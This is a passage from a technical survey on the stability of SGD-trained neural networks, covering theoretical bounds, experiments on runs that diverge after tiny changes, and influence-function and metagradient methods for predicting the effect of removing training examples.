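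−(1 + αy)x − αζ

where ζ is the noise from using a batch. Two forces act on the sharpness. Ordinary training raises it at a rate r, while oscillations along x lower it in proportion to s·x²/2, where s measures how steeply the sharpness changes with the weights. In full-batch training the oscillations persist only if the sharpness is about 2/α. Batch noise keeps them going at a lower sharpness, so the two forces balance earlier, at about

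2/α − αsσ²/(4r)

where σ² is the variance of ζ. Liao and colleagues report that this formula agrees with measurements on several networks.

When batches are much smaller than the dataset, doubling the batch size halves σ², which would also halve the gap below 2/α if r and s stayed the same. Andreyev and Beneventano found no such simple power law in their measurements, and the level also depended on the run's history. For the formula to fit, r and s must therefore vary with the batch size.

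We can also use this model to estimate how the gap between twin runs changes along the sharpest direction. Both runs use the same batches, so to a first approximation the noise ζ cancels when we subtract one run from the other, and each step multiplies the gap by −(1 + αy). The gap grows by 2% per step if the sharpness is 1% above 2/α, and shrinks by 2% if it is 1% below. Both changes are much smaller than the factor of 3 in the worst-case bound. But the model's proof assumes that the strongest downward curvature is tiny compared with the sharpness, which excludes the case that the bound has to allow for.

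Wang and Ma (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD*, cite the behaviour of the sharpness as a reason to drop the smoothness assumption, and with it the stability argument. Their bound on the gap between training and test loss is of order C^(D/2)/√n, where D is the depth of the network and C grows with the loss accumulated during training. They describe a bounded network output as their only assumption, but their theorems for gradient descent and SGD also require small step sizes that fall in stages almost as fast as 1/t. For a network with five layers, the step sizes must fall as 1/t^a with a above 5/6. The bound also doesn't limit how far apart twin runs end up.

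### Typical data and a flat starting point

One way to a better stability bound is to stop considering the worst dataset. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study on-average stability instead. They obtain a bound of the same form as Hardt and colleagues', but with a smaller constant γ in place of β. (This γ has nothing to do with strong convexity.) Up to logarithmic factors, γ is the smaller of β and

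h + ρ(cσ + √(c(R₀ − R*)))

Here h is the average curvature of the example losses at the initial weights, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the gradients. R₀ is the initial test loss, and R* is the lowest possible test loss. The constant ρ is an upper bound on how quickly the curvature changes with the weights. Steps of c/t cannot take the weights far, so the curvature stays close to its initial value during training. Training is therefore more stable when it starts in a flat region with a low loss, for example from a pretrained model. Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest using this to choose between starting points.

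The result holds for a single pass over shuffled data, with a loss between 0 and 1 that is Lipschitz and β-smooth and whose curvature also changes smoothly. The step size at step t is c/t, where c is at most the smaller of 1/β and 1/(4(2β log T)²), and T is the number of steps.

An experiment tested the bound on a small network with 18,000 weights, trained on images of handwritten digits. The bound was about ten times lower than the worst-case bound, and lower still when training started from pretrained weights. The experiment used c = 0.001, and β was estimated at 1,692. With this β, the theorem requires c to be at most about 5·10⁻¹⁰ for a run of 1,000 steps. The theorem therefore does not cover this training run, and the comparison shows only how the two formulas differ in size.

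Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay of strength μ replaces β with β − μ in their bound. With β estimated at 1,692, weight decay of strength 0.001 makes no practical difference to the bound.

### Convergence to a global minimum

Another approach ignores the path that training takes and looks only at where it ends. It relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that

½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − min F)

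for the training loss F, some μ > 0 and all weights w. The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum. The loss need not be convex, and it may have many minima. Zachary Charles and Dimitris Papailiopoulos used the condition in 2018 to prove stability bounds, which, according to Ma and colleagues, allow constant step sizes and several passes over the data.

A short calculation shows why the condition helps. Suppose the training losses F on S and F′ on S′ both satisfy it, the loss on each example is L-Lipschitz, and training reaches a global minimum w of F and v of F′.

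1. As in the argument for ridge penalties, the gradient of F′ at w has length at most 2L/n.
2. By the condition, F′(w) exceeds the minimum of F′ by at most (2L/n)²/(2μ) = 2L²/(μn²). The same holds for F at v.
3. Add the two excesses and multiply by n. The shared examples cancel, which leaves [f(w; z′) − f(v; z′)] + [f(v; z) − f(w; z)] ≤ 4L²/(μn).
4. Each bracket compares a model that has not seen an example with one that has. If z and z′ come from the same distribution, both brackets have the same expected value, which is therefore at most 2L²/(μn).

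This bounds on-average stability, and therefore the expected gap between training and test loss. With L = 1, μ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.004, the same as for a strongly convex loss. It does not depend on the step size or the number of steps. It holds even if w and v are far apart, since the two runs may end at different minima.

However, training has to get very close to the minimum. If it stops when F is still e above its minimum, the weights can be up to √(2e/μ) away from the nearest minimum, and the bound rises by up to 2L√(2e/μ). In the example, e = 10⁻⁸ adds 0.003 to the bound, while e = 0.0001 adds 0.28.

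The condition is also hard to satisfy. For example, if the two-weight network from the first section, with output a·max(0, bx), is trained to output 4 for x = 1, its loss for positive b is F = ½(ab − 4)², and the squared norm of the gradient is 2F·(a² + b²). The condition holds wherever a² + b² is at least μ, even though the minima form a curve. It fails near a = b = 0, where the gradient approaches zero but the loss approaches 8. A proof for this network would have to show that training stays away from that point.

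### Very wide networks

In a very wide network, the downward curvature of the loss can become too weak to matter. The curvature has two parts. The first comes from the loss as a function of the network's output, and it is never negative if that function is convex, as squared error is. Any downward curvature must then come from the second part, which arises from the curvature of the output as a function of the weights.

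*Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) bounds the second part by showing that the curvature of the output of a network with m units per layer is at most of order 1/√m. The result requires a smooth activation function such as tanh, a factor of 1/√m in every layer, and weights that stay within a region whose size does not grow with m.

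If the strongest downward curvature is κ/√m and α is at most 1/β, a gradient step multiplies the distance between two runs by at most 1 + ακ/√m, and T steps multiply it by at most exp(ακT/√m). With κ = 1, α = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this bound is 22,000 for a width of 100, 2.7 for a width of 10,000 and 1.1 for a width of a million. In the last case the runs separate only slightly faster than on a convex loss. To keep the bound constant as training gets longer, the width m must grow in proportion to (αT)².

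In 2021, Dominic Richards and Ilja Kuzborskij used this kind of weak downward curvature to bound the on-average stability of full-batch gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer. Cayci proves uniform stability for deep networks trained with stochastic Gauss–Newton rather than gradient descent. Stochastic Gauss–Newton rescales each step using an estimate of the curvature. The theorem also requires training inputs that are sufficiently distinguishable to the network at the start, and suitable algorithm settings.

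### Homogeneous networks

Ma and colleagues assume that the network is H-homogeneous instead of requiring c/t steps. A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number k multiplies its output by k^H. Networks without constant terms whose units compute max(0, x) have this property, with H equal to the number of layers. Normalising a layer's weights removes that layer from the count, so a deep network can still have H = 3.

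When such a network sorts inputs into two classes, its prediction is the sign of its output, which depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Ma and colleagues therefore compare the directions of the two runs' weights. A step of size α_t changes the direction as much as a step of size α_t‖w_t‖^(H−2) would if the weight vector had length 1. For H = 3, this effective step size is α_t‖w_t‖. If the length of the weight vector shrinks like 1/√t during training, steps proportional to 1/√t have the effect of steps proportional to 1/t, and the argument of Hardt and colleagues applies.

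The weights shrink under the loss that Ma and colleagues use, max(0, −y·output), which falls to zero as the output does. For them to keep shrinking at a steady rate, the training loss, measured with the weights rescaled to length 1, has to stay above half of the lowest achievable test loss. This lowest loss must be positive, as it generally is when some labels are wrong. The theorem also requires H to be above 2 and the rescaled loss to be bounded, Lipschitz and close to smooth. If training lasts several epochs, the deviation from smoothness has to vanish as n grows.

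The resulting bound is again of order T^(a/(1+a))/n when the loss is exactly smooth, but now

a = 4κ(M + β/H)/ℓ

where M is the largest and ℓ the lowest achievable loss at length 1, and κ is at least 1 and depends on the step sizes. This a can be large. Ma and colleagues illustrate their assumptions with a loss for which H = 3, ℓ = 1, M = 2.8 and β = 17. Then a is at least 34, and the bound stays below order 1 only up to about n^(1+1/34) steps. For n = 50,000, that is 1.4 epochs. A second theorem drops the Lipschitz assumption and uses a form of on-average stability instead, which raises the limit in this example to about 1.6 epochs.

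## Neural networks trained twice: measured divergence

The bounds for non-convex losses allow the gap between twin runs to triple at every step. Real networks separate far more slowly, but changing one weight in its tenth decimal place can still produce a clearly different network. How much this matters depends on whether we compare weights, individual predictions or average accuracy. Networks with different weights can give the same answers, and networks that disagree on many individual inputs can still be equally accurate on average.

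### One example replaced

To test their theory, Hardt and colleagues removed a random example from a training set and called the rest S. They made S′ by replacing a random example in S with the one they had removed. They then trained a network on each dataset with the same random seed and recorded the distance between the two networks' weights, layer by layer, every 100 steps. They did this with three image collections (handwritten digits from MNIST, small photographs from CIFAR-10 and larger ones from ImageNet) and with the Penn Treebank, a text collection, where the networks learned to predict the next word.

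The distance grew sublinearly with the number of training steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It also tended to rise and fall with the gap between training and test error. Both usually increase as training goes on, so this correlation does not prove that one causes the other.

On ImageNet, Hardt and colleagues also found that the distance between the two networks stayed considerably smaller when they replaced the example at the end of each epoch rather than at the start. Their proof for non-convex losses relies on the same effect.

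Two runs with the same seed can still differ for reasons other than their training data, because some graphics-card libraries give slightly different results each time they carry out the same operation. If the twin runs used such operations, part of the measured distance came from this hardware noise. The noise would not explain why an early replacement had a larger effect than a late one.

### One small displacement

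In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this source of error by making all computations deterministic, and confirmed that two undisturbed runs gave exactly the same network. They then trained a network for t steps, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly and trained both to the end on the same data, with the same batches and the same random changes to the images.

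The experiment still tells us about data changes, because the first use of a differing example is also a small displacement of the weights. If a batch of b examples contains z in one run and z′ in the other, the step moves the runs apart by

(α/b)·‖∇f(w; z) − ∇f(w; z′)‖

From then on, the training steps that the two runs share affect this gap just as they would an artificial one. But the differing example returns in every epoch and adds to the gap again, an effect that a single artificial displacement does not reproduce.

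The main experiments trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with batches of 128, or about 64 epochs. The step size rose to 0.1 during the first 2% of training (the warm-up) and then fell. Kwok and colleagues moved the weights either along the gradient of a random batch or in a random direction. When they moved all the weights, the smallest displacement was 0.01% of the typical length of the initial weight vector. They also tried moving a single weight.

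We can compare these displacements with the effect of replacing one example. By the initialisation formula, this network's weight vector starts with a length of about 50, so the 0.01% displacement is a distance of 0.005, and the single-weight displacement is about 0.000005. Halfway through the first epoch, the step size is about 0.04. If the gradients of z and z′ differ by a vector of length 1, replacing one with the other at that point moves the runs 0.04/128, or about 0.0003, apart, which is between the two displacements.

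### Loss barriers

To find out whether two trained networks had ended up in different valleys, Kwok and colleagues measured the loss barrier between them. They computed the training loss at 11 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two weight vectors. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the value interpolated between the losses at its two ends. For a convex loss, it is always zero. For the loss (w² − 1)²/4 from the previous section, the barrier between the minima at −1 and 1 is 0.25, which is the loss at w = 0.

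Two networks can compute the same function even if there is a barrier between them. In the first section's example, a·max(0, bx), swapping the weights 1 and 4 doesn't change the output. Halfway between the two settings, both weights are 2.5, and the output for x = 1 is 6.25 instead of 4. With the loss ½(ab − 4)², the barrier is about 2.5. In larger networks, reordering the hidden units can create such barriers.

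Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for a reordering of one network's units that would bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. The reordering they found did not lower the barriers. A better search might have found one that did, but they consider this unlikely because the same method lowers barriers between networks with different initial weights. The networks' internal responses to the same images also differed more when the barrier was higher.

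### The sensitive early phase

Kwok and colleagues found that displacing even a single weight at the very start of training reliably led to a barrier. It made little difference whether the displacement was along a gradient or in a random direction. The same displacements caused much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, after 125 steps. By the halfway point, only a displacement of 10% of the initial scale still caused a barrier. Later in training, the network also tolerated random displacements better than displacements along a gradient, which are the kind a changed example causes.

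With 50,000 training images, an epoch takes 391 steps. If training shuffles the images, a differing example is equally likely to be first used at any of these steps, so it has a 32% chance of being used within the first 125. In most pairs of twin runs, the networks are still identical when the most sensitive period ends. This may partly explain why early replacement had a larger effect in the experiments of Hardt and colleagues.

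In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues had found an early unstable phase with a similar method. They also copied a partly trained network, but trained the two copies with different batch orders and different random changes to the images. Copies made very early ended up with a barrier between them, while those made after the first few epochs ended up far apart in weight space but without a barrier. New noise kept separating the copies until the end of training. Kwok and colleagues showed that one step of such noise is enough to cause barriers, though lower ones.

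Zhou, Yang and colleagues located the end of the sensitive phase more precisely in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025). They displaced the weights by 10⁻⁷ at various times, kept the later randomness identical, and compared the networks at various later times. For VGG-16, another image classifier, a substantial barrier appeared only if they displaced the weights before about step 2,500 and compared the networks after it. For ResNet-20, the change came between about steps 100 and 500, consistent with the rapid fall that Kwok and colleagues saw by step 125.

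Zhou and colleagues conjecture a link with another change that occurs at about the same time. A gradient step on one image also changes the network's output on other images, by an amount that depends on both images and on the current weights. The pattern of these effects changes rapidly in the early phase and more slowly afterwards. In linear regression, where we could follow the distance exactly, this pattern never changes.

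### Fast growth that levels off

Kwok and colleagues found that, over the whole of training, neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially, and each curve was nearly the same for all sizes of displacement. If training behaved like a linear system with a fixed amount of downward curvature, the distance would grow exponentially and stay proportional to the initial displacement.

One of their fine-tuning experiments illustrates this well. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of image, displaced its weights near the start of further training on CIFAR-10, and measured the final distance:

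| Displacement, relative to initial scale | Final distance | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

Making the displacement 1,000 times larger raised the final distance by less than 3%, so the smallest gap must have grown by a factor nearly 1,000 times that of the largest. We would expect this if small gaps grow quickly at first, then more slowly once the runs are far enough apart. The barriers stayed at zero throughout, so a large distance in weight space does not imply separate valleys.

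Divergence can grow very fast early in training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one weight of an image classifier by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, about 5·10⁻¹⁰ in their example. After three epochs, or about 290 steps, the two networks had accuracies of 41% and 31%. By the end of training, their accuracies were almost equal again, at 90.1% and 90.0%.

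The distance between the weights in this run was not reported, but suppose it reached 0.1 after three epochs. That would require average growth of only 7% per step. At the worst-case factor of 3 per step, the distance would have reached 0.1 in just 18 steps. Growth of 7% per step is still exponential, but it cannot continue for long, because another 290 steps at that rate would bring the distance to about 30 million.

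Summers and Dinneen made the same change to a linear classifier, whose loss is convex. As the theory predicts, the two runs stayed almost identical throughout training, and no test prediction changed. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to make the runs diverge.

### Training settings

Kwok and colleagues also compared ways of training the network on CIFAR-10:

- A network with 8 layers instead of 20, but with wider layers, was the most stable. They did not vary width and depth separately, so either could be responsible.
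- Extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training also helped. Combining it with the wider network helped more, but barriers still appeared after displacements at the very start.
- Training with Adam made the network less stable than training with SGD. Adam is an optimiser that uses running averages of past gradients to set a separate step length for each weight.

In the main text of their paper, they write that larger batches improve stability and that weight decay reduces it, but in an appendix they write the opposite about both.

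The theory agrees with the results on width and warm-up. In very wide networks the downward curvature becomes weak, and the shorter early steps of warm-up amplify a gap less. Shorter steps also reduce the direct effect of a differing example that SGD draws early. These experiments do not measure that benefit because they fix the size of the displacement.

Networks are usually much more stable when they start from pretrained weights than from random ones. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for the ResNet-50, but not always for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT that had 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the version with the longest pretraining had the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also led to higher barriers when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on mathematics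 problems.

They suspect that very long pretraining fits a model too closely to its original data and makes it fragile. Higher barriers did not mean worse results, though. On one of the two BERT tasks, accuracy after fine-tuning was 84%, 89% and 91% for the three versions, from least to most pretraining. The distance between the weights was closely related to the height of the barrier in most of the image classifiers, but had little or no relation to it in the fine-tuned BERT models.

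### Individual predictions

Summers and Dinneen measured how often two trained networks gave different answers to the same test input. They compared pairs of networks whose starting weights differed only by the smallest possible change to one weight with pairs in which every source of randomness differed.

| Network and data | Disagreement after changing one weight | Disagreement when all randomness differs |
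|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Small language model, Penn Treebank | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.30% | 0.56% |

In all cases but the last, the tiny change had about the same effect as choosing new initial weights, a new data order and everything else. The last case was an easy task on which the network was over 99% accurate.

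Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated this test with a 9-layer ResNet, multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, pairs of networks that differed only in this weight change disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with different seeds. In shorter training runs, the weight change had a smaller effect than different seeds, with 7.0–7.5% disagreement compared with about 8.5%. With 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave the same spread in accuracy as varying the initial weights, data order and image augmentation together, so the effects of these sources of randomness did not add up.

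Jordan also notes that changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect to changing one weight. Of these results, this is the closest to a change in the dataset. Replacing one example usually moves the weights by far more than the smallest change to a 32-bit number. We should therefore expect twin runs to disagree, after long training, about as often as two runs with different seeds, as long as the example appears early enough in training. This is an inference, because none of these disagreement experiments replaced just one example.

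How long training stays sensitive to small changes depends on how divergence is measured. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then introduced randomness. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the randomness began at the start. This is compatible with the rapid fall in sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found, because they displaced their copies only once, whereas these networks received new noise at every later step. Networks without a barrier between them can also disagree on individual inputs, so predictions can remain sensitive after barriers have disappeared.

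### Language models during pretraining

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, made similar displacements while training a language model with 77 million weights. They displaced the weights at one of ten points in a 5,000-step run, then trained the displaced and undisplaced copies on the same batches. When a displacement of relative size 10⁻⁵ came at step 2,000, the copies disagreed 1,000 steps later about the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) in 27% of cases. When it came at step 4,000, they disagreed in only 1–1.5%.

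In runs with three different seeds, the most sensitive tested points were at steps 1,500, 2,000 and 3,500, not at the start of training. Liu and colleagues compared the predictions of copies trained for at most 2,000 steps after the displacement, while Kwok and colleagues measured barriers at the end of training, so the two studies' timings may differ because of the models or the measures.

The average loss hardly changed, even for the sensitive point. Many of the changed predictions were near-ties, in which a tiny shift in the probabilities puts a different token first. In one test with 200 two-choice questions, 28 answers changed but accuracy stayed at 56.0%, so 14 answers became right and 14 became wrong. Generated text changes more easily because each token depends on the ones before it. None of the two copies' generated texts matched after the displacement at step 2,000, while 75% matched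 after the one at step 4,000.

Liu and colleagues trained with a version of Adam and found that displacing its running averages had about the same effect as displacing the weights. The distance between the weights of twin Adam runs is therefore an incomplete measure of how far the runs have separated. A differing example also changes the running averages, and two runs with equal weights but different averages will take different next steps.

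A model with 1.5 billion weights was less sensitive. After 1,000 further steps, the copies disagreed on the most likely token in 2.3% of cases, and 36% of generated texts differed. Accuracy on standard tests changed by less than 0.75 percentage points on average. In the smaller model, Liu and colleagues lowered the disagreement to 0.83% by damping the updates during sensitive periods, but this noticeably raised the loss, by 0.11.

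*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds, which set both the initial weights and the order of the data. The models first become more similar, then quickly diverge, and finally, except for the smallest, start to converge again. Larger models converge faster in this last stage. The models agree more on frequent words than on rare ones.

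Occasionally a run goes wrong. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 training runs, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Most runs developed very similarly, but a few were outliers. Two of the runs with 410 million weights had sudden jumps in their loss, and *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that their final predictions differed from those of the other runs much more than usual.

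### Average accuracy

Jordan trained the 9-layer ResNet 60,000 times with different seeds, for 64 epochs each. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Almost all of this variation came from which images happened to be in the test set. When Jordan split the test set in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the other half.

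The reason is that the networks make nearly independent errors. In 36.2% of the runs the network labelled test image 776 correctly, and in 60.7% it labelled image 796 correctly. If the two results were independent, a network would get both right in 21.97% of the runs, and the measured figure was 21.83%. Each image therefore acts like a separate biased coin. If p_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong, the variance of the accuracy on m test images would be

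(1/m²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. From the small difference, Jordan estimated that true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, varies by only 0.033 points between runs. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) confirmed with 10,000 runs per setting that even in much shorter training, the variance of true accuracy is at most a fifth of the variance on the test set.

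A related argument explains why disagreement can be high when accuracy is so steady. Take a task with two classes, and suppose that a share q of the networks assigns an image to class 1. Jordan uses an earlier finding that trained networks are approximately calibrated as a group, which means that about a share q of such images really belong to class 1. A random network is then wrong with probability

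q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The expected disagreement between two randomly chosen networks equals their average error rate, whether there are two classes or more. For Summers and Dinneen's ResNet-14, disagreement was 10.7% and the error rate was 10.0%. On ImageNet, disagreement was 20.7% but the error rate was 28.1%, so the rule is only approximate.

Average accuracy varies more between training runs in some cases. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT on a small dataset 1,000 times, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version of the model and 2.08 for the larger one. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, it was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 for only 4 epochs, it was 0.52 points.

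The variation was modest in a much larger language model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights. Their average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a test of grammar differed by up to 1.6 points.

### One pair of runs and the average over many

Individual twin runs can differ greatly even when uniform stability is good, because uniform stability compares expected losses over the random choices. Suppose that replacing one training example lowers the share of runs that label image 776 correctly from 36.2% to 36.1%. The expected error on that image changes by 0.001, but if twin runs behave like runs with different seeds, one network will be right and the other wrong in 46% of pairs. For such networks, multiplying the parameter distance by L gives a valid but very loose bound on uniform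 stability.

Averaging the predictions of several networks brings the result closer to the expectation and makes it more repeatable. Summers and Dinneen found that disagreement on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.7% between single networks to 2.9% between groups of ten. Averaging five snapshots from a single training run, each taken after the step size had fallen to zero, lowered disagreement to 6.1% without extra training.

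The same randomness makes the effect of one example hard to measure by retraining. We would need nearly two million runs on each dataset to distinguish 36.2% from 36.1% by counting correct answers, if we require the difference to be two standard errors.

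## Predicting the effect of removing training examples from a neural network

If we fix every random choice, as in twin runs, the trained model depends only on the data, so random variation no longer obscures the effect of one example. We can then calculate how the model changes when the data changes, instead of bounding the change or averaging it over many runs.

Give each example z_i a data weight ω_i that multiplies its loss during training. Ordinary training has ω_i = 1 for every example, and setting ω_i to 0 removes one. Let φ be any number we can compute from the trained model, such as its loss on a particular test photograph. The influence function is the list of derivatives ∂φ/∂ω_i, taken at the point where all data weights are 1. It gives a straight-line prediction of what happens when we remove a set R of examples:

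φ after removal ≈ φ − Σ ∂φ/∂ω_i

where the sum runs over the examples in R. Twin datasets fit the same scheme if we list both z and z′, with data weights 1 and 0 for S and 0 and 1 for S′.

### The classical formula

Suppose that training finds the exact minimum ŵ of a strongly convex training loss. We can then find the derivative in three steps:

1. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so (1/n)Σ ω_j∇f(ŵ; z_j) = 0.
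2. This remains true as ω_i changes and ŵ moves with it. Differentiating with respect to ω_i gives (1/n)∇f(ŵ; z_i) + H·∂ŵ/∂ω_i = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.
3. Solving for the derivative gives ∂ŵ/∂ω_i = −(1/n)H⁻¹∇f(ŵ; z_i).

Removing z_i lowers ω_i by 1, so it moves the model's weights by about H⁻¹∇f(ŵ; z_i)/n. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz, this change has norm at most L/(γn), which matches Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for deleting one example.

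The formula can be much more accurate for some examples than for others, even in a regression with one weight and the loss ½(xw − y)². Suppose three examples have x = 1 and y = 1, and a fourth has x = 3 and y = 6. The best weight is 21/12 = 1.75, and H is 12/4 = 3. For each of the first three examples the gradient is 0.75, so the formula predicts that removing one of them raises the weight by 0.75/(4·3) = 0.0625. The weight actually rises by 0.068. The formula predicts that removing the fourth example lowers the weight by 0.19, but the weight actually falls by 0.75, to 1.

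The predicted change is the actual change multiplied by 1 minus the example's leverage, so it is too small. The leverage is 1/12 for each of the first three examples and 3/4 for the fourth. In a dataset of thousands of examples, most leverages are tiny, so the formula is nearly exact for linear regression.

### From regression to networks

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied this formula, which grew out of statistical work of the 1970s and 1980s, to modern machine-learning models. The main obstacle was the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights and is far too large to invert. But multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only about as long as computing a gradient, and an iterative method can find H⁻¹∇φ using only these products. The same H⁻¹∇φ works for every training example, since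 its inner product with an example's gradient gives that example's influence on φ.

Koh and Liang first tested the method on logistic regression with 55,000 handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on a test image, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes after they removed each image and retrained the model. For a support vector machine, the formula greatly overestimated the changes because the curvature of the hinge loss does not indicate how close an example is to the loss's corner. When they rounded the corner very slightly for the calculation, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

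"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also reports a test on a small network with 2,616 weights that had not fully converged. The network's Hessian had negative curvature in some directions, so the researchers added a constant to the curvature in every direction, which is known as damping. The predicted and measured changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. However, the researchers measured each change by removing the image and continuing training from the final weights, rather than retraining from scratch.

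*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that influence-function estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their accuracy also depended on weight decay and the choice of test example.

One reason is that the formula describes a minimum, but network training usually stops before reaching one. In the flattest direction of the earlier linear regression example, changing a label by 1 moves the weight by 0.00995 after 100 steps. The classical formula gives 1, which would be the change if training continued forever.

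The Hessian may also have no inverse, because a network with more weights than examples typically has directions in which the training loss is flat. Damping solves this problem and partly imitates early stopping. In the regression example, damping of 1/(αT) = 0.1 lowers the formula's result from 1 to 0.0099. But when there are many minima, the starting point and the path determine which one the run approaches, and a formula that uses only the final weights cannot take the path into account.

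Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much these problems explain the errors. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, they compared influence estimates with the results of deleting one example and retraining from the original initial weights. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

The same estimates agreed well with the solution to a different problem, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. That problem is to adjust the trained network's weights to raise the loss on the deleted example, while keeping the weights and the predictions on the training data close to what they were. The classical formula therefore estimates the effect of making a trained network partly forget an example, not the effect of training without it. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for some purposes, such as finding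 mislabelled examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a study of linearised influence for groups, also uses this local problem as its reference instead of retraining.

### Differentiating through the training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix all random choices and differentiate the training run, without assuming that training ends at a minimum. Earlier methods aimed to predict the average result over many seeds, so even a perfect prediction would miss the chance variation in a single run.

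For SGD with batches of b examples, a step with data weights is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (α/b) Σ ω_i∇f(w_t; z_i)

where the sum runs over the batch. The final output is thus a very long formula in the data weights, and the chain rule gives its derivatives. The calculation works backwards from the end of training:

1. Train the model once and compute Δ_T = ∇φ(w_T), the derivative of the output with respect to the final weights.
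2. Go back one step, to step t, and recover the weights w_t and the batch. For each example in the batch, add −(α/b)⟨Δ_{t+1}, ∇f(w_t; z_i)⟩ to that example's total.
3. Compute Δ_t = (I − αH_t)Δ_{t+1}, where H_t is the Hessian of the batch's loss at w_t.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the start of training. The total for example i is then ∂φ/∂ω_i.

The matrices I − αH_t also determine how a very small gap between twin runs changes at each shared step. With Adam, the calculation differentiates through the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights.

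For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0 and is trained for two steps with the loss ½(w − y)² and a step size of 0.5. The first step uses an example with y = 1 and moves the weight to 0.5. The second uses an example with y = 3 and moves it to 1.75. If the output is the final weight, then Δ_2 = 1, and the second example's total is −0.5·(0.5 − 3) = 1.25. Going back one step halves Δ to 0.5, so the first example's total is −0.5·0.5·(0 − 1) = 0.25.

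The method therefore predicts a weight of 1.5 without the first example and 0.5 without the second, and both predictions are exact. With both removed, it predicts 1.75 − 1.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, but the weight would actually stay at 0. The prediction is wrong because the second step halves the first step's contribution, and a sum of separate effects cannot represent this interaction.

The backward calculation needs the weights from every step in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY. It saves the state of training at k points and reruns the stretches between them when it needs the missing states, dividing each stretch again in the same way. For T training steps, REPLAY runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times and stores on the order of k·log_k(T)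 states. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, that is four runs and about 30 stored states. The paper defines a metagradient as the gradient of a model's output with respect to any choice made before training, and uses metagradients to select useful training data and to construct harmful data.

### Tests on retrained models

To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples and retrained with the same random choices. For each test example, they computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses of the retrained models, then averaged over test examples. A value of 1 means the predictions rank the retrained models in exactly the right order, and random predictions would score 0 on average.

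With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predicted losses were also close in size to the true ones, whereas the earlier methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph.

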